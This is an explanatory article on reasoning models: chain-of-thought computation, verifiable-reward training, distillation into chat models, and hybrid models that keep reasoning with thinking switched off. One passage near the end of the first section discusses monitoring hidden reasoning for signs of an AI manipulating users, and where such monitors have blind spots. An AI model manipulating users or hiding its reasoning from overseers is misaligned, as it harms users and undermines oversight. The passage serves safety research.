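# Reasoning-model labels and how much step-by-step reasoning language models already do

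## What the label "reasoning model" can mean

A reasoning model is a language model that a company sells, or an analyst classifies, as reasoning at length before it answers. OpenAI introduced the label in September 2024 with its o1 model, and competitors soon followed. Companies sell other language models as instruct models, meaning assistants that answer directly. Both products run on the same kind of neural network and produce text in the same way. Turing Post (2025), an AI newsletter, remarked that the field still had no solid definition of a reasoning model. Its July 2026 update describes reasoning as a built-in, often configurable capability of the leading models.

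### Why writing steps down adds computation

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. To produce a token, the model runs its whole network once over the text so far, which is called a forward pass. The network has a fixed number of layers, so a pass can perform only a fixed number of operations in sequence, no matter how hard the question is. The model then adds the new token to the text and runs again. The number of passes can grow, however, and each pass can read the tokens that earlier passes produced.

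A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before or while answering. For example, a model that answers 983 × 43 at once writes the result from left to right, so it has to work out the leading digits first, even though they depend on the sum of everything else. A model that writes out its work can start with the partial products: 36,000, 3,200, 120, 2,700, 240 and 9. It can then add them in a running total: 39,200, 39,320, 42,020, 42,260 and finally 42,269. Each line needs one small operation on numbers that are already in the text.

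Leaving out the running total can make the answer wrong. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes networks with about 10.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), very few by current standards. The researchers trained them to write partial products and then add them all in one step. Given 983 × 43, the model handled the single-digit products and the zeros correctly but then gave the wrong total, 43,992. A network of the same size adds two numbers almost without error, yet multi-digit multiplication scored zero in two of the training runs. The paper's explanation is that six layers are too few to add as many as nine terms at once. This is based on reading the model's output token by token, which is weaker evidence than a proof, but it agrees with what theorists have proved about larger classes of problem.

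Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network design. Theorists had found simple problems, such as checking whether two points in a network of links are connected, that a standard transformer cannot solve in general if it answers immediately after reading the input. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that intermediate tokens lift this limit by an amount that depends on how many there are. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the length, transformers can recognise every regular language, meaning every pattern that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can check. This result assumes a slight change to the standard design and some widely held conjectures. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that even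 a small increase in the permitted number of steps enlarges the set of problems that transformers can solve.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) shows the same dependence in trained models. Its task resembles following a few cups through a long series of swaps, where each position depends on the one before. Small transformers with a chain of thought reached perfect accuracy at every input length, but fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain. Without a chain, they failed once the input was too long for their depth. Open-weight reasoning models, given the problem in words, also dropped to the baseline without their chains.

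Models can still do some multi-step work without writing out the steps. The proofs concern inputs that grow without limit, whereas four-digit multiplication has a fixed size. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) reports that models as large as GPT-4 fail to multiply two four-digit numbers, and that ordinary fine-tuning does not fix this. A model succeeded after training with written steps that the researchers gradually removed. It had learned to carry the intermediate results inside its forward passes.

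It also matters whether the steps come before or after the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) prints two responses to a riddle about something dark in the morning that is first ground and then drowned. The "non-reasoning" response opens with "sugar cube" and then justifies that answer line by line. The "reasoning" response works through the riddle's lines first, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on the coffee bean. Both responses contain step-by-step text, but in the sugar-cube response it comes after the answer and so cannot affect it.

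### Training on answers that a program can check

Developers first train a model to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. They then refine it, partly by reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's outputs and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from a program that checks the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the second method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Reasoning training uses such rewards to make a model reach correct answers through a long chain of thought.

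The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually simple recipe for its experimental model R1-Zero. According to Bergmann's IBM explainer, *What is a reasoning model?*, DeepSeek's prompt told the model to put its thought process between one pair of markers and its final answer between another. DeepSeek gave the model one reward for a correct answer and another for using the markers properly, but did not grade the steps themselves. Breunig writes in *What exactly are “reasoning” and “thinking” models?* that the responses grew longer during training because longer ones were more often right. The chains also had faults, including endless repetition and mixed languages.

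The markers around the thought process are called thinking tags, and the text between them is the reasoning trace. R1-Zero's training rewarded use of the tags separately from correct answers. A model can therefore learn the format and the problem-solving to different degrees, and it can write reasoning steps without tags.

### Where the label came from

People were asking language models to write out their steps well before o1. On the day o1 launched, Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* described the new models as an extension of the trick of adding "think step by step" to a prompt, which he traced to a May 2022 paper. By October 2023, Merrill and Sabharwal treated "chain of thought" and "scratchpad" as established terms.

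OpenAI added training on a large scale. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that reinforcement learning taught o1 to use its chain of thought productively, and that accuracy rose both with more of this training and with more time spent on each answer. OpenAI's product announcement of the same day (2024) uses the new label almost in passing, when it reports that GPT-4o solved 13% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the mathematics olympiad and "the reasoning model" solved 83%. *Learning to reason with LLMs* gives the same two figures for AIME, a hard American school competition, as majority votes over 64 attempts. With a single attempt per problem, o1 scored 74%, so the 83% reflects extra computation at test time as well as the training.

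In the announcement, OpenAI also said it chose the name because it considered the advance large enough to justify "resetting the counter back to 1", and it promised to keep releasing GPT models alongside the new series. The label therefore referred to both a training method and a product line from the start, and the two were easy to confuse.

### Four facts behind one label

The label "reasoning model" can mean that a model's developer put it through reasoning training. Outsiders can seldom check this, and it isn't always clear which models count, because a model can also acquire long chains of thought by distillation, which is training on another model's outputs. DeepSeek made reasoning versions of other companies' models by training them on R1's outputs. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* points out that reasoning traces ending in correct answers are also good training data for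 non-reasoning models.

The label may instead describe how much intermediate text a model writes, which is more a property of a response than of a model. OpenAI's current developer guide gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem's difficulty.

A software developer may care mainly about the interface, and whether the reasoning steps arrive separately from the answer. Modular, whose software runs language models, describes reasoning as a model generating chain-of-thought text, which the system returns separately from the answer. Companies also choose how much of this text to show users. DeepSeek's chatbot displayed R1's trace as the model wrote it, while OpenAI hid o1's trace and showed a summary.

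Finally, the label can name a product line, in which case the seller decides which models it covers. One product may be both a reasoning and a non-reasoning model, since hybrid models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet offer a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode under a single name.

The cases below separate these facts from one another.

| Case | What fits the label | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1, with "Think step by step!" added to the prompt (Breunig) | It writes intermediate steps | It belongs to an ordinary product line |
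| s1, a model fine-tuned on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces (Bergmann) | It writes long chains and beat o1-preview at competition mathematics | That fine-tuning was imitation of examples, without reinforcement learning |
| The non-reasoning version of Grok-3 (Epoch AI) | It does well in mathematics, and Epoch AI uses it to illustrate what training on traces can do | Its seller does not call it a reasoning model |
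| GPT-5.5 with its effort setting at "none" (OpenAI) | OpenAI lists it among its reasoning models | The setting tells it to skip the reasoning |

### What published definitions rely on

Bergmann defines a reasoning model by its training, as a language model "fine-tuned to break complex problems into smaller steps" before it gives a final output. He calls reinforcement learning the central innovation, but his examples also include s1 and the models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, which learned by imitation. The definition fits these examples only if it allows any fine-tuning that produces the steps. It then covers a wide range of models, and it sets no minimum for how long or how useful the steps must be.

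OpenAI's current guide defines reasoning models as those that "use internal reasoning tokens before producing a response", and does not mention training. This definition depends on written steps and on an interface that separates them from the answer. Customers cannot see the tokens, although OpenAI bills them as output. Read literally, the definition makes GPT-5.5 a reasoning model in one request and not in the next, depending on the effort setting. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, rejects the setting "none", so it always fits the definition.

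An older OpenAI guide, *Reasoning best practices*, divides the company's models by family name into "reasoning models", such as o3 and o4-mini, and "GPT models", such as GPT-4.1. This worked while the two series had different names, but it doesn't work for a catalogue in which the reasoning models are also called GPT.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, needed a rule it could apply to well over a hundred models, so it classified them by release date. It treats every model released up to and including GPT-4.5, on 27 February 2025, as non-reasoning, apart from seven that it names, and every later model as reasoning. This rule makes GPT-4.1, released that April, a reasoning model, although OpenAI classed it as non-reasoning. It also counts as reasoning models the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, which Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025) ranked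 as the most intelligent non-reasoning model, and a Qwen3 model with "Instruct" in its name.

Epoch AI says it chose the rule for simplicity. The rule does little harm in Epoch's own analysis because the group fits its trend lines only to models that set a new record on release, and none of these three did. Anyone who used the classification to compare individual models would get wrong answers.

SemiAnalysis' glossary entry *Reasoning model* gives two inconsistent definitions. Under the plain-English one, a reasoning model generates "long hidden chains of thought", which would exclude DeepSeek-R1 in its own chatbot, where the chain of thought is visible. The technical definition omits "hidden" and requires only that the model be trained to spend extra tokens "before or alongside" the answer.

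Which of these meanings people choose matters when they use the label as data. The label can change how a model is tested. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of tokens, to 0 for non-reasoning models and 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends another value. The label can also affect forecasts. Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year on its capability index, against 6 for non-reasoning models, but it cautions in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) that the split is "not a perfectly clean dichotomy", because heavier reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and reasoning tokens all arrived within the same few months. Forecasts will differ depending on whether the gain is attributed to the tokens or the training. The label matters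 for oversight too. OpenAI hoped to monitor o1's hidden chain of thought for signs that the model was manipulating users, and Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call such monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. But an overseer who reads only the traces of models sold as reasoning models will miss the steps that other models write in their ordinary answers, and whatever any model works out inside its forward passes.

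## How ordinary chat models are trained to reason in steps

A model sold as an ordinary assistant may have had a lot of training in step-by-step reasoning. Some of it comes from pretraining, the initial phase in which the model learns to predict text. More comes when developers fine-tune the model on sample answers, some of which a reasoning model may have written, and when they apply reinforcement learning to problems with checkable answers. Two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, publicly described much of this process for their chat models DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) and Kimi K2 (July 2025).

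### Worked solutions in the pretraining data

Textbooks, forum answers and lecture notes are full of problems solved line by line, and a model that learns to predict such text also learns to produce it. DeepSeek tested V3's base model, which had only been pretrained, on GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. The model solved 89.3% of the GSM8K problems when given eight sample problems in the prompt.

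Developers also prepare such material deliberately. In *Kimi K2*, the Kimi Team (2025) describes rewriting high-quality mathematical documents in a "learning-note" style to strengthen the model's mathematical reasoning. The team measured how much rewriting helped with factual questions but gives no figure for mathematics, so the size of the effect on K2's reasoning is unknown.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models of 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial word problems with worked solutions, so they knew exactly what each model's training data contained. They varied how often pretraining included simple two-operation problems in an unfamiliar setting (a school instead of a zoo, for example), then applied reinforcement learning to problems in both settings. The skill carried over to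 the unfamiliar setting, even for problems with 20 operations, when that setting made up 1% of the pretraining examples, but not when it made up 0.1% or less. The researchers also tried an intermediate phase, which kept the pretraining objective but used harder problems. With the same computing budget, this phase followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Some of the skill credited to reinforcement learning may therefore come from text used earlier in training.

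### Fine-tuning on written solutions

A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may not follow a question with a careful solution. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on pairs of questions and good answers. If those answers show their working, the model tends to do the same.

Models can write these solutions instead of people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 method called STaR, in which a model generates its own worked solutions and then trains on the successful ones. Developers now widely use the same idea, called rejection sampling, in which they generate many candidate answers and keep only those that pass a check. For Kimi K2, the candidates came from specialised in-house models and from an earlier Moonshot model, K1.5. Language models or human judges then filtered the candidates.

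K1.5 was a reasoning model like o1 and DeepSeek-R1, so this part of K2's fine-tuning was also distillation. It is unclear how much of K1.5's step-by-step reasoning remained after filtering. DeepSeek described the same step more fully for V3.

### DeepSeek-V3's lessons from R1

DeepSeek presented V3 as a chat model and compared its mathematics scores with those of other "non-o1-like models". But V3's fine-tuning data for mathematics, programming contests and logic puzzles began with an internal version of R1, DeepSeek's then-unreleased reasoning model. R1's answers were accurate, but DeepSeek found them overthought, too long and badly formatted. To keep the accuracy without these faults, the engineers put another model between R1 and V3.

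The engineers first built an expert model for each domain, such as code or mathematics. Its fine-tuning data included each problem twice, once with its original response and once with R1's response and a system prompt (a standing instruction) that asked for reflection and verification. They then trained the expert with reinforcement learning, using a high temperature setting so that its answers varied widely and mixed the two styles. After hundreds of steps, the expert had learned to use R1's patterns without the system prompt. The engineers then had the experts answer problems, selected good answers by rejection sampling, and fine-tuned V3 on them.

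The full fine-tuning set had 1.5 million examples. For creative writing, role-play and simple questions, DeepSeek used answers from its older V2.5 model and had human annotators check them. DeepSeek says the training process brought R1's "verification and reflection patterns" into V3. V3 had no separate reasoning trace, so any verification or reflection had to appear in its ordinary answers.

DeepSeek measured the effect by training V2.5 once on short worked solutions and once on data from the experts. MATH-500 contains competition mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

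| Test | Accuracy, short solutions | Accuracy, distilled data | Average length, short solutions | Average length, distilled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 74.6% | 83.2% | 769 | 1,510 |
| LiveCodeBench | 31.1% | 37.4% | 718 | 783 |

In mathematics, the answers almost doubled in length as accuracy rose by 8.6 points. In programming, accuracy rose by 6.3 points with answers only 9% longer, which suggests that the distilled data improved the steps as well as adding more of them. The experiment used V2.5, so it shows what the method can do but not how much V3 gained. DeepSeek also credited distillation for V3's lead in mathematics, including 39.2% on the 2024 AIME against 9.3% for GPT-4o. This comparison is weaker evidence because the two models differ in many other ways.

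### Rewards for correct answers

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems is older than the label "reasoning model". *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces it to two 2024 projects, DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3. The DeepSeekMath paper came out in February 2024, seven months before o1, and applied the method to an instruction-tuned model.

V3 went through a stage of this kind after its fine-tuning. For some mathematics problems, a program compared the final answer with the known one, and for programming problems it ran tests on the code. A learned reward model scored answers that no fixed rule could check. DeepSeek's algorithm, called GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question and gives each one an advantage:

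advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely, including the tokens that spell out the working. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) points out that this reward depends only on the final answer. The reward favours written steps if answers with steps are right more often, but it can also leave in place steps that contribute nothing. The paper concludes that such rewards are not enough to make the written reasoning matter to the answer.

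Kimi K2's reinforcement learning trained one model jointly on many kinds of task, with different kinds of reward. Its makers class K2 as "non-thinking", yet several of the rewards could favour written steps, including those for answering mathematics and science questions correctly, solving logic puzzles such as Sudoku and cryptarithms, and writing code that passed tests, both in programming contests and in real software projects. For mathematics, science and logic, the team kept only problems of moderate difficulty. When a model gets every answer to a question right, or every answer wrong, all the rewards are equal and it learns nothing from comparing them. Working through the steps is most likely to make the difference on problems in between, though the team did not test this directly.

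For open-ended requests, K2 compared pairs of its own answers against written criteria. The stated aims of this part included "depth of reasoning", but one of the core criteria favoured succinct answers. The team also set a token limit for each type of task, and cut off and penalised answers that exceeded it. Reinforcement learning tends to lengthen answers, and the team thought the extra length was often not worthwhile outside reasoning tasks. Overall, the training rewarded steps that led to a correct answer within the limit. Answers could still include many steps, since most of the team's "non-thinking" tests allowed up to 8,192 tokens per answer.

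### New abilities, or better use of old ones

If reasoning training mainly teaches a model when to use abilities its base model already has, then a chat model built on the same base has those abilities too but uses them less reliably. If the training creates new abilities, the "reasoning model" label reflects a difference in what the models can do, not just in how reliably they do it.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256, so a large k reveals abilities that a normal test would miss.

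On a single attempt, the models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models in mathematics, programming and visual problems. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9% at 128 attempts. In another run, the single-attempt score rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although this check covered only two problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes good solutions more frequent but does not take a model beyond what its base can do. In their tests, distillation did, and a model trained on R1's traces stayed well above its base model as the number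 of attempts grew.

One objection is that more attempts also allow more lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a problem as solved only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and on this measure it reports that training helps at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had checked some reasoning by hand and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that their base model solved, and for five of six hard AIME problems. Guessing therefore can't explain all of the base models' success, but the hand-checked samples are too small to show how much it does explain.

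Two other teams tried to reproduce the effect of the training inside the base model. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, studied nine pairs of base and reasoning models. They sorted the reasoning models' sentences into types of step, such as verifying a result, and for each type found an adjustment to the base model's internal activity that produces that kind of step. In the combined system, the base model wrote the text, and the reasoning model determined which adjustment to apply and when.

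For the four models trained only with reinforcement learning, this recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap on average while adjusting roughly 5–12% of tokens. In the largest of these pairs, the base model scored 61.1% on MATH-500, the combination 81.8% and the reasoning model 95.8%. For models trained at least partly on written demonstrations, the average recovery was only about 11%. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation adds new ones. They acknowledge that the 11% figure could also reflect a weakness in their method. The reasoning model also helped to train the adjustments, so it contributed more than timing to the combined system.

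Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used a simpler combination. Reinforcement learning had raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 10.00% to 19.32% on 120 AIME problems. The researchers let the base model write, but substituted the trained model's top choice of token wherever it differed from the base model's. This happened at about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Even making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% of the gain. But accuracy fell to 4.48% when a fixed rule inserted "Wait", another of the trained model's habits, so the word helped only in the right places. The combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so each contained about 250 of the trained model's choices, and every one could alter what the base model wrote next.

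The case that reinforcement learning creates new abilities relies mainly on problems that the base model almost never solves. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues report that models trained on artificial text-transformation tasks acquired new skills during reinforcement learning by combining old ones. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a similar test in an invented grammar that rewarded only the final answer. The trained model solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful answers helped at first, but the gains then levelled off.

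Related evidence comes from larger models. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems into longer ones for training. A model with 4 billion parameters then scored 69.39% on chains of three problems, compared with 40.27% after reinforcement learning on single problems. Because both scores follow reinforcement learning, the comparison does not show that the base model lacked the ability. *ProRL* reports that much longer training uncovered strategies that base models did not find even with extensive sampling. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the gains from this longer training shrank after thousands of steps and that performance sometimes got worse.

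In other experiments, skills did not combine so easily. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that called for a new strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts worked well if the earlier fine-tuning had included two-part problems. Without those two-part problems, it brought no improvement, even though the model had the separate skills. The paper notes that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports more success at combining skills if fine-tuning teaches the component skills first.

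Differences in difficulty may explain much of the disagreement. Zhang, Neubig and Yue pretrained their small models on problems with two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning improved single-attempt accuracy on such problems but never raised pass@128, the same pattern Yue and colleagues had found. The base model only occasionally solved problems with 11 to 14 operations. Training at that level raised pass@128 by up to 42%, and the gain extended to still harder problems. Training that started too far beyond the model's range failed. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that a model that never produces a correct answer never receives a reward to learn from. The paper still argues that reinforcement learning can produce new abilities, because a model can build up a long solution from parts it can already solve.

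This account fits most of the results, but it comes from tiny models and artificial problems. Outsiders cannot apply it precisely to a commercial model without knowing what its pretraining data covered. For familiar school and competition mathematics, the evidence suggests that training helps a model make better use of abilities it already has. On problems closer to the limit of what the base model can do, training seems able to produce new combinations of those abilities.

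### What large-scale reasoning training still adds

Users normally ask a question once, and the trained model does much better than the base model when each gets one try. In a bigger run of their AIME experiment, Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that the trained model solved 19.77% of the problems on a single attempt. The base model needed four attempts to reach 20.79%, and most users don't have an answer key for picking out the correct one.

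That comparison is with a base model that had no reinforcement learning. V3 and K2 both had some and were also fine-tuned on answers from stronger reasoners, so the gap between them and a reasoning model should be smaller. The training may also change how the network works internally. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that new attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, emerge in reasoning models during this training.

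The clearest remaining difference is how long a model keeps working. In the AIME experiment, reinforcement learning doubled the average answer length from 3,248 to 6,504 tokens. o1's results had shown that a long chain, used productively, helps a good deal on hard problems. DeepSeek and Moonshot trained their chat models to reason in steps but also pushed them to be brief, DeepSeek by selecting concise solutions and Moonshot by penalising answers that ran over the length limit. On a problem that needs a longer answer, a model trained this way may stop before it has found its mistake.

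## Why turning thinking off does not stop the reasoning

A user or developer can turn a hybrid model's thinking on or off with a switch. Turning it off leaves the reasoning trace empty, but this only affects the text between the thinking tags. The model can still write out its steps in the answer itself, and tests of many hybrid models show that it often does.

### How the switch works

Before a model reads a conversation, software formats it with a chat template that marks where each turn begins and ends. In Qwen3, a family of open-weight models that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, the switch that turns thinking on or off is part of this template. When a developer sets enable_thinking to false, the template starts the model's turn with an empty pair of thinking tags, and the model continues from there. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) compared the formatted prompts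 for the two modes and found that they differ only in these tags. Both modes use the same network and parameters.

Users can also add /no_think to a message, and the model then writes the empty pair of tags itself. If a conversation contains several such instructions, the model follows the latest one.

The tags have this effect because of how Alibaba's Qwen team trained the models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the team first put its largest models through reasoning training and then fine-tuned them on a mixture of thinking and non-thinking examples. The thinking examples had a long trace between the tags, while the non-thinking ones had empty tags followed directly by the response. The non-thinking examples covered mathematics and programming as well as lighter tasks such as role-play. The largest models could therefore already reason at length before they were trained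 on the non-thinking mode. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that most of the smaller models learned both modes by distillation from the larger ones.

This procedure does not restrict what the model writes after the closing tag, and the template sets no length limit. A step written in the answer can help with the next step just as it would in the trace. In its model card for Qwen3-4B, Qwen calls the parameter a "hard switch to strictly disable the model's thinking behavior" and says it brings the model into line with the older Qwen2.5-Instruct models. The switch keeps the trace empty, but the answers that follow are not much like Qwen2.5's.

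Researchers use the same trick on reasoning models that have no switch to turn thinking off. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) reproduces a prompt called NoThinking, which fills the trace with a ready-made sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking," and closes the tag. The prompt also tells the model to reason step by step, which it can then do only in the answer.

### Qwen3's answers with thinking off

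*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares Qwen3-8B, with thinking on and off, to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model of similar size that has no thinking mode. The tests were the 2024 AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table gives accuracy and average output length.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, thinking | Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
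|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.33%, 11,395 tokens | 24.00%, 4,062 tokens | 6.67%, 1,729 tokens |
| MATH-500 | 92.82%, 4,384 tokens | 82.90%, 958 tokens | 59.94%, 703 tokens |
| GPQA | 59.14%, 7,451 tokens | 47.93%, 1,365 tokens | 30.15%, 775 tokens |

Turning thinking off in Qwen3 cut its output on AIME by almost two thirds and lowered its accuracy by 39 points. But its non-thinking answers were still more than twice as long as those of Qwen2.5. Wang and colleagues also looked for signs of reasoning by counting words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which often mark a change of mind. They found 184 in Qwen3's non-thinking AIME answers and none in Qwen2.5's. In one geometry problem, Qwen3 left its trace empty, worked through numbered steps in the answer, interrupted itself with "Wait — this is not correct" and finally gave 51. In thinking mode it found the right answer, 113.

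Thinking mode produced 12,184 of these words on AIME. Adjusted for length, they were about 24 times as frequent as in non-thinking mode. The non-thinking answers therefore seem to be mostly straightforward working, with much less checking and backtracking.

The comparison with Qwen2.5 mixes the effect of the switch with differences between model generations. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model 60.80% on MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 is drawn, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model 49.80%. Some of Qwen3's lead therefore predates any training on thinking tags. The baseline scores also vary within Wang and colleagues' paper, where other tables give Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 13.33% on AIME 2024 and about 75% on MATH-500. The wording of the question matters too, because the geometry prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, as Qwen recommends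 for mathematics benchmarks, so the model was partly following instructions.

### Training the two modes apart

For a fairer comparison, Wang and colleagues trained three versions of the Qwen2.5-7B base model, each on 80,000 mathematics examples with the same settings. Training for the first version used only thinking examples, which DeepSeek-R1 had written. Training for the second used only non-thinking examples, which were ordinary worked solutions. Training for the third, a hybrid, used a 5:4 mixture of thinking and non-thinking examples.

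On AIME 2024, the version trained only on ordinary solutions averaged 583 tokens and scored 2.33%. The hybrid, in non-thinking mode, averaged 5,744 tokens and scored 23.33%, not far below its 29.33% in thinking mode. Its non-thinking answers contained 6,437 of the reflection words, while the other model's had none. Both models used the same base model and settings, so the extra reasoning most likely came from the thinking examples in the hybrid's training mixture.

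The effect was much smaller in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama hybrid's non-thinking answers averaged 1,289 tokens, compared with 632 for the version trained only on ordinary solutions. However, its thinking mode scored 10.00%, far below the 40.67% of a version trained only on thinking examples. How the two modes interfere evidently depends on the base model.

Several changes made the non-thinking answers shorter. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 140,000 mixed examples instead of 20,000, its average answer length on MATH-500 fell from 2,214 tokens to 776. They also shortened answers by using different questions for the two modes, including more non-thinking examples, and training on thinking examples alone before introducing the mixture. These gains did not carry over well to other subjects. After training on 140,000 mathematics examples, the model still averaged 4,583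 tokens on GPQA's science questions in non-thinking mode.

Wang and colleagues' final recipe combined the larger dataset with training in two phases. They compared it with their original recipe, which used 80,000 examples mixed from the start. These are the results in non-thinking mode, including those on MMLU-STEM, a multiple-choice test of science and mathematics:

| Measure | Original recipe | New recipe |
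|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, accuracy | 63.16% | 63.60% |
| MATH-500, average length | 1,086 tokens | 586 tokens |
| MATH-500, reflection words | 5,917 | 522 |
| MMLU-STEM, accuracy | 80.97% | 60.61% |
| MMLU-STEM, average length | 2,014 tokens | 957 tokens |
| MMLU-STEM, reflection words | 24,653 | 4,017 |

The recipe maintained accuracy in both modes on MATH-500, but not on MMLU-STEM, despite the general claim in the paper's summary. Non-thinking accuracy on MMLU-STEM fell by 20 points, to below the 66.25% of the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Thinking-mode accuracy stayed at about 85%, so the model still had the scientific knowledge. Non-thinking accuracy probably fell because many of the correct answers had depended on reasoning written out in that mode. The recipe's two phases account for only part of the reduction in answer length, since the extra data alone had already brought the MATH-500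 average down to 776 tokens.

Separating the modes can also weaken the thinking mode. In *Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and Bloem (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 1,500 thinking examples and between 375 and 6,000 non-thinking ones. Average accuracy in thinking mode fell from 22.4% with the fewest non-thinking examples to 19.9% with the most. The drop is small and the test had only 375 questions, but accuracy fell whether the thinking examples came first, last or mixed in with the others. Developers who want fully distinct modes may therefore have to accept lower scores in both.

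### Newer hybrid models

More recent models show the same behaviour, some of them more strongly. In *HRBench*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on the 2025 AIME. With thinking off, it scored 53.3% and wrote 12,800 tokens per answer on average, more than Qwen3-8B had written on the 2024 AIME with thinking on. With thinking on, Qwen3.5-9B scored 70.0% and wrote 23,100 tokens.

The researchers tested six models on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. The averages were as follows:

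| Model | Thinking | Non-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 11.8%, 26,600 tokens | 18.7%, 14,000 tokens |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.9%, 16,400 tokens | 42.4%, 5,500 tokens |
| gpt-oss-20B | 36.4%, 19,700 tokens | 24.5%, 800 tokens |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 51.5%, 13,500 tokens | 27.0%, 915 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67.4%, 3,200 tokens | 63.7%, 1,700 tokens |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.9%, 8,900 tokens | 72.3%, 2,400 tokens |

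Four of the six models have a simple on-off switch for thinking. With thinking off, they still wrote between 1,700 and 14,000 tokens, and none lost more than four points of accuracy. The other two, gpt-oss and Seed-OSS, have effort levels and a token budget instead. Their non-thinking answers averaged under 1,000 tokens, and their accuracy fell by about 12 and 24 points respectively. This pattern would make sense if much of the useful reasoning had moved into the answer, although the six models differ in many other ways.

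Two of Ning and colleagues' test settings could have lowered the Qwen3.5 models' scores with thinking on, so the results don't show that thinking makes these models worse. They made the models choose the most probable token at every step. Qwen warns against this setting in thinking mode in its model card for the earlier Qwen3-4B, because it can cause endless repetition. Ning and colleagues also stopped every answer at 32,768 tokens.

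### Asking for the answer alone

Length and reflection words are rough measures of reasoning, since padding can make an answer long and a short answer can still contain the decisive calculation. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined the content by having a language model judge whether the text before the final answer contained at least one step of inference, such as a calculation, a comparison or the elimination of an option. Five people independently labelled responses and agreed with the judge 98.8% of the time on average.

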